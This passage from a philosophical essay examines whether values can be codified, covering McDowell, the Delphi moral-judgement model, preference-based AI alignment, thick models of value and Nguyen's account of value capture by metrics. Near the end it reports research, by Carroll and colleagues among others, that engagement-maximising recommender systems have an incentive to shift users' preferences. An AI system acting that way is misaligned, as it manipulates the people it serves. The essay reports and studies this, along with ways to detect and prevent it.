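2. If we could codify this knowledge, we could write down general principles and get the right answer in every case by applying them mechanically to the facts.
3. However carefully we write the principles, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes us as wrong, even though we haven't changed our minds about anything.
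4. So her knowledge doesn't consist of principles.
5. That doesn't make it irrational, because even in arithmetic, going on correctly doesn't ultimately rest on a formula.
6. So a virtuous person knows what to do case by case, because of the way she sees each situation.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose Ana adopts the rule that she should visit her parents whenever they ask. Her father asks out of habit on the weekend of her audition, and would be upset to learn she had missed it for him. She adds an exception for important events. Then he asks in the same words on the weekend of another audition, but this time he is frightened, and the exception gives the wrong answer. She could add fear to the rule, but sooner or later she would meet a case where the longer rule was wrong too.

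McDowell doesn't prove that this would go on forever. He expects anyone with an adult moral outlook to recognise it from experience. But the rules we have experience with are short enough to say aloud, and their failure is poor evidence that a vastly longer rule would fail too.

The fifth premise comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. He can misread any formula we give him, just as he misread the first. McDowell concludes that people agree about how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and that no formula underlies this. He can fairly use the example against the prejudice that consistent judgement must have a formula behind it. But the example can't support the third premise, because it applies equally to adding two, which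 we can program a calculator to do.

### Words with no outline from outside

McDowell's case looks stronger for thick concepts, such as "cruel" or "loyal", which describe and evaluate at once. If "cruel" could be split into a description, something like "causes suffering on purpose", and an attitude of disapproval, someone who had never shared the attitude could learn the description alone and pick out the same acts as the rest of us.

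In a 1981 paper, McDowell doubted that values reduce to rules. A slap can be cruel, but so can a silence, a truthful remark at the wrong moment, or a surprise party for someone terrified of crowds. A dentist may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel. Philosophers who follow McDowell call concepts like cruelty shapeless, meaning that cruel acts have nothing in common that someone could see without understanding why people mind cruelty. They needn't mind it themselves, but they must be able to take up the point of view of those who do.

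In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied with an argument about how we learn words like "cruel". If one act is cruel and another is not, they must also differ in some other way. Children hear the word applied to a limited number of acts and then apply it to new ones, mostly in agreement with everybody else. This would be a miracle if cruel acts had no pattern that could be described in ordinary terms.

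Suppose we describe each act by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it caused pain and whether the other person had agreed to it. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of act, and 2^1024 ways to sort them into cruel and not cruel. If a child has learned the verdict on 100 kinds, 2^924 of those ways still fit what she has learned, and exactly half of them make any given new kind cruel. She can apply the word to new kinds of act only if she already expects some ways of sorting acts rather than others.

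McDowell can accept all of this and say that her own reactions supply the expectation. She flinches at the silence as she flinched at the slap. Jackson and his colleagues could answer that whatever makes people flinch is also a pattern, which we could describe by describing people. They seem right that a pattern exists. But if describing it means describing human sensitivities in full, nobody could spot it by looking only at the acts, which is most of what McDowell wanted to show. The two sides are closer than they appear, and they now disagree largely about how long and complicated the description would be.

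### A network that learned from examples

A neural network might be able to learn such a pattern without anyone stating it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They collected 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from paid online workers and trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, to predict them. On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi matched people's judgements 92.8 per cent of the time.

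Some of Delphi's answers are hard to reconcile with any short rule. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labeled throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say they used examples instead of principles because programs are bad at resolving conflicts between rules. For example, when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people. This is close to McDowell's reason for giving up on principles, though they drew the opposite conclusion about machines. They also report that Delphi scored 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of its training examples, or fewer than two thousand. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model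 that later ones have overtaken, scored 79.5 per cent without any examples.

These results favour Jackson and his colleagues, because a program that learns from a limited set of cases and gives the right answer on new ones must have found some pattern. Nobody can extract that pattern from Delphi's 11 billion parameters and state it as a principle. But Delphi is still a finite procedure that turns any description into a verdict, so it is a codification in a broad sense.

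But Delphi learned from within the evaluative outlook. Its makers started from a model trained on a huge amount of human writing, which is full of praise and blame. People also wrote the descriptions, and whoever wrote "to please a child" had already noticed the one fact about the bear's death that mattered. McDowell's kind person has to notice such facts herself, among everything else going on around her. A fairer test would be to give a program a recording of an afternoon and ask it whether anyone had been cruel.

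Delphi also made the kind of mistakes that McDowell's third premise predicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it "reasonable" to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's makers found it weak on unlawful acts. Being in a hurry never excuses running a red light, though many people would excuse it in an emergency. But an undertrained network would make the same kinds of mistakes, and Delphi kept improving as its makers gave it more data. Mistakes would support McDowell only if no amount of further data removed them.

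Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that even a perfect score would be irrelevant, because a program like Delphi could at best reproduce what a particular population thought at a particular time. In this case, that population was a group of workers who were mostly educated, white and American. A perfectly accurate Delphi trained in a slave-owning society would presumably have approved of slavery. Talat and colleagues hold that ethics is a continuing debate in which people challenge accepted views, and that an average of existing views can't replace it.

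They also find that the data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible health advice rather than a moral judgement. They deny that Delphi merely describes opinions, since the answer "you shouldn't" is an instruction to the user.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we look for patterns in many people's considered judgements. He later added that these judgements and principles of justice should correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only half of this process. The journal version describes a program that predicts the moral judgements of American participants, and that claim holds up well. Talat and colleagues' objection applies when somebody treats the prediction as a reason to act.

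### What alignment researchers mean by values

The same dispute now matters in practice in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably act according to human values. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, fit a utility function to their choices with a version of the logit model, and train the system to score highly on that function.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers in this field take values to be. They started from four influential papers, gathered 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept the 94 that were about aligning systems with values. Two annotators read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

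| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

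The best-known figure, the 79 per cent of papers marked "no definition", is among the less secure, while the findings about measurement and preferences are much firmer. Two people who each marked a random 79 per cent of the papers "no definition" would agree about 67 per cent of the time (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67), and the annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time. Smart and colleagues write that agreement averaged around 85 per cent, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70 per cent. They discussed and settled some of the disagreements, but not all.

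The survey started from four papers that helped establish the practice of training systems on human preferences, so most papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too. The survey is good evidence about that line of research up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

Researchers can also use preferences without confusing them with values. One of the four starting papers, on how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, says that the method aligns the system with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Smart and colleagues quote this passage themselves. A researcher may not need a theory of value to stop a chatbot from insulting people.

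### The case against preferences

Smart and colleagues drew partly on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which rejects what it calls the preferentist approach. Under this approach, utility functions represent what people care about, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an aligned system satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

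One objection to modeling values as preferences is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for ranking one option above another. A system that has only a person's ranking therefore can't predict what that person would want if their circumstances changed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough to add features to the model, such as by scoring each job for loyalty and for music and making utility a weighted sum. First, a weighted sum always produces a ranking, even for someone who can't weigh the two values against each other. Second, loyalty isn't a feature one can read directly from a job description. Similarly, to judge whether an act is *helpful*, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then work out whether the act brought her closer to it.

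They propose modelling decisions in three stages instead.

- **Evaluate.** A separate procedure for each value assesses the options. One ranks Ana's jobs by their music and another by loyalty.
- **Commensurate.** A further procedure combines these assessments where the person can do so in that context, and leaves options unranked where she can't.
- **Decide.** She acts on the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete.

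The model derives preferences from values, so it can distinguish an Ana who stays because she is loyal from one who stays because she is afraid, and predict that the two will choose differently when circumstances change.

The proposal is still mathematical. A computer could in principle run every stage, so the proposal requires that we can compute whether an act is loyal, which McDowell doubted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest taking the meanings of such words from language models, which seem to have learned roughly how people use them. That may well work, but each evaluation procedure would then contain something like Delphi, so we could inspect the structure around the thick concepts but not the concepts themselves.

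Because preferences shift with time and context, they also think an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. This avoids having to find Ana's one true ranking. But "good assistant" is as hard to codify as "kind", so the standard is still hard to apply.

### Thick models of value

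Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, develop this into a programme they call thick models of value. They reject preferences and also criticise writing values down in plain language, as some AI companies do. If developers instruct a system to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas without answering. All three are helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which one the developers meant.

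A thick model adds structure that limits what can count as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which determines whether a sentence is well formed but leaves speakers to choose what they say. In their account, a model might exclude whatever a person wants only as a means, such as wealth, or include a norm only if some community practises it. It might also record that one value improves on another. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact could come to see both as parts of respecting the person she is talking to, and understand from that when each should give way.

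The most developed example comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who drew on Taylor and Chang. They had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. The model helped people work out what they would pay attention to when choosing what to say, such as whether a reply was supportive, and recorded that as the value. If asked for preferences, people might have said only which choice ChatGPT should recommend, and if asked for a written statement, they might have supplied a slogan.

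This formalism records more than a ranking does. It includes reasons and links between values, which a utility function does not record. A computer could search those links or check them for cycles.

In another respect it is a retreat, because the mathematics organises judgements that people, or language models trained on people's writing, have already made. A grammar checker can reject an ill-formed sentence without understanding it, but no program can tell from the word "wealth" whether a miser wants money as a means or for its own sake. Somebody has to ask him and interpret the answer. Somebody also has to judge whether respect really improves on honesty and tact. A value recorded in words such as "supportive" is open to much the same complaint that Edelman and colleagues make about "helpful".

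This retreat may be sensible, since Taylor and McDowell would both say that those judgements can't come from anywhere else, but it makes the programme less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. Edelman and colleagues want to filter out slogans, fads and addictions, and few people would defend an addiction as a value. Loyalty to a political party is harder to classify. One person repeats the party's slogans to fit in, while another regards the party as part of who she is, and whoever designs the interview has to decide how to tell them apart.

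Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Researchers could usefully test the approach by building a ranking, a written statement and a thick model from the same interviews. They could then use each one to advise the interviewees in situations the interviews hadn't covered, and ask them months later which advice they stood by.

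## How measuring values changes them

Asking people months later whether they stand by a model's advice is a fair test only if the model hasn't changed them in the meantime. Someone who spends a year reading a description of her values may come to agree with it because she keeps reading it. People may also start doing whatever raises their scores, or wanting high scores for their own sake, because they can see the scores and so can the employers, teachers and friends who reward them.

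The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has written at length about how this happens. His account starts with a claim about data.

### What data leave out in order to travel

In "The Limits of Data", an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen argues roughly as follows.

1. Institutions collect data so that people who have never met can combine and use them.
2. Such data can include only what all these people will understand in the same way, so they leave out whatever depends on local knowledge or a shared history.
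3. Anyone who justifies a decision by data alone therefore takes into account only what strangers can share.

Nguyen uses his own essay marking as an example. He gives each student several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. In the comments, he can judge an essay by what the student was trying to do and draw on hours of conversation in class. A distant admissions officer couldn't do much with thousands of such comments, but she can average the grades.

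The first step is true of most official statistics, but some data don't need to be understood by outsiders. Nguyen allows that specialists in forensic medicine can collect data for each other that rely on their shared training. How much the data leave out therefore depends on who will use them.

Nguyen illustrates the second step with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. A hide was an old English unit of land, the amount needed to support an average family, so a hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one in a desert. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same living, which ten acres each would not have done. But only someone who knew the soil, the fish and the deer could judge how big a hide was, so large bureaucracies tended to switch to acres.

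An official could record soil, rainfall and game in extra columns beside the acreage and recover much of what acreage alone leaves out, but someone has to choose the columns. The international classification of diseases, which governments use for mortality statistics, has separate categories for falls from a bed, a chair, a wheelchair and a commode, but groups falls from trees, haystacks and embankments under "other". Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied the system, conclude that it covers urban accidents in more detail than rural ones.

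Written comments have also become easier to combine, because a language model can sort thousands of them quickly. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations successfully predicted survey answers, which suggests that rich information can be more portable than Nguyen allows. But some of it is still lost. For example, a program given the comment "much braver than your last essay" may have no information about what the student was afraid to say last time.

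The third step follows from the second, but it applies only to decisions that people justify by data alone. Nguyen describes officials who came close to this. When Congress worried about favouritism in arts funding, it pushed the National Endowment for the Arts towards judging projects by ticket sales, which measure popularity rather than originality. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by how many traffickers they convicted. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer traffickers to convict, so it would have appeared to be failing.

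These examples show only that some metrics are bad. Nguyen later claims that metrics deprive people of concepts they need to make sense of their experience, and Henderson, in *Metrics create hermeneutical injustice*, raises a similar objection. He thinks the claim leaves unclear how many metrics Nguyen means, since a sentence like "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" can be true even though only some mosquitoes do. In the argument about data, Nguyen seems to mean that every widely shared metric leaves something out. That is plausible, but the loss may be trivial, as when a ministry counts hospital beds.

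The argument also concerns institutions rather than mathematics, so a model of one person can include some things that a national statistic leaves out. Nguyen can follow the rule "exercise every day until I get that warm, cheerful feeling" because he recognises the feeling, but a large organisation couldn't apply it consistently. Similarly, utility functions that Ana wrote for her own use could include a score for how absorbed she gets when she plays, even if nobody else could assign that score.

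### Why institutions prefer numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". According to OKDIARIO's *C. Thi Nguyen, filósofo americano*, Nguyen uses Porter's work to explain why officials often don't add their own judgement to the data. An official who only follows the data avoids personal responsibility for the result. Suppose Ana's hospital refuses her leave to look after her parents. Her manager will find it easier to say that Ana scored 61 points and needed 65 than to say that other people seemed to need the leave more. Ana will probably never meet the person who set the threshold at 65 and decided what earned points.

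People also tend to assume that a number is impartial. *Wonders without number* describes computer science students, and even some of their teachers, who struggle to distinguish "quantitative" from "objective". Nguyen adds that "objective" can mean either that a judgement is accurate or that anyone following the procedure would reach the same one. A legal limit of 0.08 per cent blood alcohol is objective in the second sense, because different officers with breathalysers get about the same result. It is a less accurate measure of who is unfit to drive, because some people are impaired below the limit and others only above it.

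Porter (1994) also argues that quantification changes the world as well as describing it, because it imposes new meanings and makes old ones disappear. Sociologists call part of this commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric. While philosophers ask whether two values have a common measure, sociologists study who introduced one, who gained power from it, and what is at stake when someone insists that a thing can't be compared.

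The history of school grades is an example. According to the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whom Nguyen cites, evaluating a student in the United States once required close communication with the teacher. Early grading systems varied from school to school and were meant to encourage learning. Schools standardised them mainly to help administrators and employers, and to let students transfer. Once every student had a grade point average, anyone could rank a poetry student against a chemistry student, even if the two had tried to learn different things.

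Commensuration, or measuring different things on a common scale, could even destroy what people use it to compare. If Raz is right that friends don't treat companionship as something to exchange for money, people who got used to pricing their evenings together would lose that kind of friendship rather than find out what it was worth.

### Three ways a step count can go wrong

Suppose Ana starts counting her steps because she wants to be healthy and enjoys moving. She aims for 10,000 a day, the number Kavenna's fitness app rated as good.

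In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose an hour of walking gives Ana 6,000 steps and 1 unit of fitness, while an hour of swimming gives her no steps and 2 units. She normally spends equal time on each, so her steps are a perfect guide to her fitness gain. In a week with two hours of each, she gets 12,000 steps and 6 units. If she then aims at steps and walks for all four hours, her steps double to 24,000, but her fitness gain falls to 4 units.

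People can also game a measure without changing what they want. If Ana's insurer gives a discount to anyone who averages 10,000 steps a day, she could strap the step counter to her dog and get the discount without walking.

Nguyen calls the third problem value capture. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, says that it happens when three conditions hold.

1. Someone's values are rich, subtle or still developing.
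2. Her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of a value, which is usually simplified or quantified.
3. This version, unaltered, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

Nguyen describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on holiday to Europe with one of his relatives. The couple turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

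Ana would be in the same position if she cut short her cello practice to walk around the block until she reached 10,000 steps, and then judged from that number that she had had a good day. This could happen even if she had no discount to gain and her steps were still an excellent guide to her health, so value capture can occur without Goodhart's law or gaming. The reverse is also possible. If she gives up swimming only for the insurer's discount, her steps become a worse guide to her fitness, but she still knows that she would rather swim.

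Nguyen doesn't count every use of a metric as capture. Ana might aim for 10,000 steps a day but ask herself every few months whether she feels better, and then keep, change or drop the target. She is still guided by her fuller idea of health. If her knees began to hurt, she would walk less, whereas someone whose values had been captured might keep going. Nguyen also describes a halfway case, in which a person sincerely says she cares about health but judges each day by her step count.

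It is harder to explain what is wrong with value capture. Many people buy a step counter because they expect the number to motivate them, so they have agreed to its influence. People also get most of their values from parents, friends, teachers and others. Nguyen accepts both points and doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. He is undecided about whether it violates our autonomy, and argues instead that it tends to make lives go worse. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he says we learn which values suit us by living with them and noticing whether we are absorbed or bored, and we adjust them accordingly. Someone who adopts a metric as she finds it never makes these adjustments.

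C Thi Nguyen's own example is rock climbing, where climbers grade routes by difficulty. According to Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), the more he wanted to reach the next grade, the worse he climbed, until another climber advised him to savour the moment. He then began to pay attention to the pleasure of the movement.

A critic could reply that people also adjust their values badly. If Ana keeps changing her idea of fitness to suit how she feels, she may stop exercising, and a fixed target could help because she can't alter it. Nguyen's argument is therefore strongest where a person's own experience is a better guide than a general standard. Experience is likely to be the better guide to what makes exercise enjoyable, but is much less likely to be for blood pressure.

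### What rankings did to law schools

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how American law schools responded to the *US News & World Report* rankings. *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators, and on what prospective students wrote to each other online.

According to Nguyen's summary, before the magazine published the first law-school rankings, applicants chose schools by reading about them, visiting, and talking to people. Some schools concentrated on academic research, others on corporate law or on serving poor communities nearby, so choosing between them made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula gave most weight to the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that focused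 on serving its local community could fall in the rankings, and then lose donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder found that most schools had given up their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

Some schools also gamed it. For example, they moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, which the formula ignored at the time.

None of this shows that the schools' values had changed. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports that most educators criticised the methods behind university rankings and resented their influence, but could not ignore how a change in rank affected applications, alumni and employers. A dean in this position is responding to an incentive. In 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to the magazine, which suggests at least the richest schools could still act on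 a different view of their purpose.

Nguyen thinks the students were the ones whose values were captured. Most seemed to assume that the aim was to get into the "best" school, and that the rankings settled which school was best. Some had a practical reason to care about rank, since employers look at rankings too, but Espeland and Sauder found that most cared about rank directly.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about schools. Students who discuss applications online may be unusually concerned with prestige, and we can't compare them with similar students who applied in the same years without rankings. It is also hard to tell from a forum post whether someone wants a high rank for itself or for the job it might bring. Nguyen gives another example where the motive is easier to tell. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life,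 with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments came to care a great deal about their positions even though no concrete reward depended on them. They may still have wanted the prestige, but the ranking had created it.

Nguyen says the same thing happened to him. In 99% Invisible's *The Score*, named after his 2026 book, he describes coming to assume that success in philosophy meant moving up the rankings of journals and departments, though nobody had told him so. He grew so bored with his writing that he almost left the profession, but then he went back to the questions that made him curious.

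### What metrics make possible

Metrics can also reveal facts that local experts miss or hide. Suppose nurses trained abroad suspect that they get more than their share of night shifts at Ana's hospital. Each manager may have a sensitive, well-informed reason for every rota, and only a count across all the wards would show the pattern. Nguyen himself calls the demand for public data a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and concedes that relying on trusted experts can let corruption in. The points system that refused Ana's leave would also protect her from a manager who disliked her.

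Strangers also need shared measures to act together. Nguyen gives the examples of cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, which require millions of people to aim at the same thing and know whether they are getting closer to it. But shared measures can leave out things people value, even when people choose the targets themselves. In a slightly fictionalised story from Nguyen's university, humanities staff resisting budget cuts agreed to push for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creativity, but they had no way to track it from year to year, so they left it out. Nguyen uses the term "value swamping" for the danger that targets a large group sets together will come to dominate what each member cares about.

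In an interview about *The Score* carried by LiveNews.co.nz, Nguyen concedes that metrics often capture something real. He calls counting steps a "middling proxy for activity", though it misses skill and absorption, and an afternoon of climbing can register fewer steps than an ordinary day. OKDIARIO reports that he also thinks it absurd to imagine we could abandon large-scale standardisation and retreat to an idyllic anarchy.

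He proposes what he calls value federalism. Some laws work best nationally and others locally. Similarly, a society might want one precise target for emissions but leave musical taste and family life to the people concerned. This doesn't settle the many cases in between, such as schools, which have to suit particular children and also give employers some idea of what a stranger has learned. But it makes the dispute about metrics more manageable, because people can argue about the right scale for each value separately.

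### Models that fit because people changed

Value capture makes it harder to interpret a successful model. Suppose an economist predicts that Ana will spend every free evening doing whatever earns her the most steps. In her first month with the step counter, the prediction is right on 12 evenings out of 30. A year later, it is right on 27. The predictions improved because Ana changed, not because the economist revised the model or learned more about her.

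Recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online, could produce the same effect on a much larger scale, because they affect people's behaviour and then learn from it. Suppose Ana clicks on half of the cookery videos she sees and on 60 per cent of the videos of people quarrelling. A system built to maximise clicks will show her more quarrels. If she develops a taste for them and starts clicking on 80 per cent, a program that always predicts she will click on them will be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 60. Anyone who treated her clicks as evidence of what she wanted all along would be partly measuring the system's influence.

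In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that a recommender system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends it to. They trained a model to estimate how different recommenders would shift users' preferences, and showed in simulations that penalising unwanted shifts could prevent manipulation while still producing engagement. But the simulated users' preferences changed according to rules the researchers had chosen, so the results show what a system could do if people changed in that way. They don't measure how much real people's preferences change.

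In a field experiment on Spotify that David Holtz and colleagues released in 2020, some users got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and others got podcasts that were popular with people like them. The personalised recommendations increased listening by about 29 per cent, but made each person's choices about 12 per cent less varied. People's listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered, which suggests that the effect didn't come only from which podcasts the app displayed.

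Other experiments have measured political opinions, which may change less easily than tastes. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

In a 2023 experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or to the newest posts first for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some political questions, but people who switched away from it didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they stopped using it.

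This could also explain why the Facebook experiment found so little. It removed the algorithm from people who had mostly been using it for years, and if the algorithm's effects persist after it is removed, removing it can't show what they were. The X result also creates a problem for modellers who infer someone's interests from the accounts she follows, because in that experiment an earlier algorithm had partly shaped which accounts people followed. Still, both experiments measured political opinions, and neither shows that recommenders generally make people easier to predict.

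It is not always bad when something outside us changes what we want. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend who explained what thrilled her about it, and then developed his own taste. If Ana comes to love walking for its own sake after a year with a step counter, the economist's model may fit her because she has discovered something she likes. Her choices alone won't show whether this has happened, but what she does when the counter breaks would be informative.

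A company could at least measure how much of its model's success comes from changing people. It would save a copy of the model at the start of the year. During the year, the live system would choose videos for most users, while a small, randomly chosen group would see a varied selection instead. At the end of the year, the company would show both groups the same hundred videos and use the saved copy to predict their clicks. If the predictions were more accurate for the group that used the live system, the system had made some of its own predictions come true.
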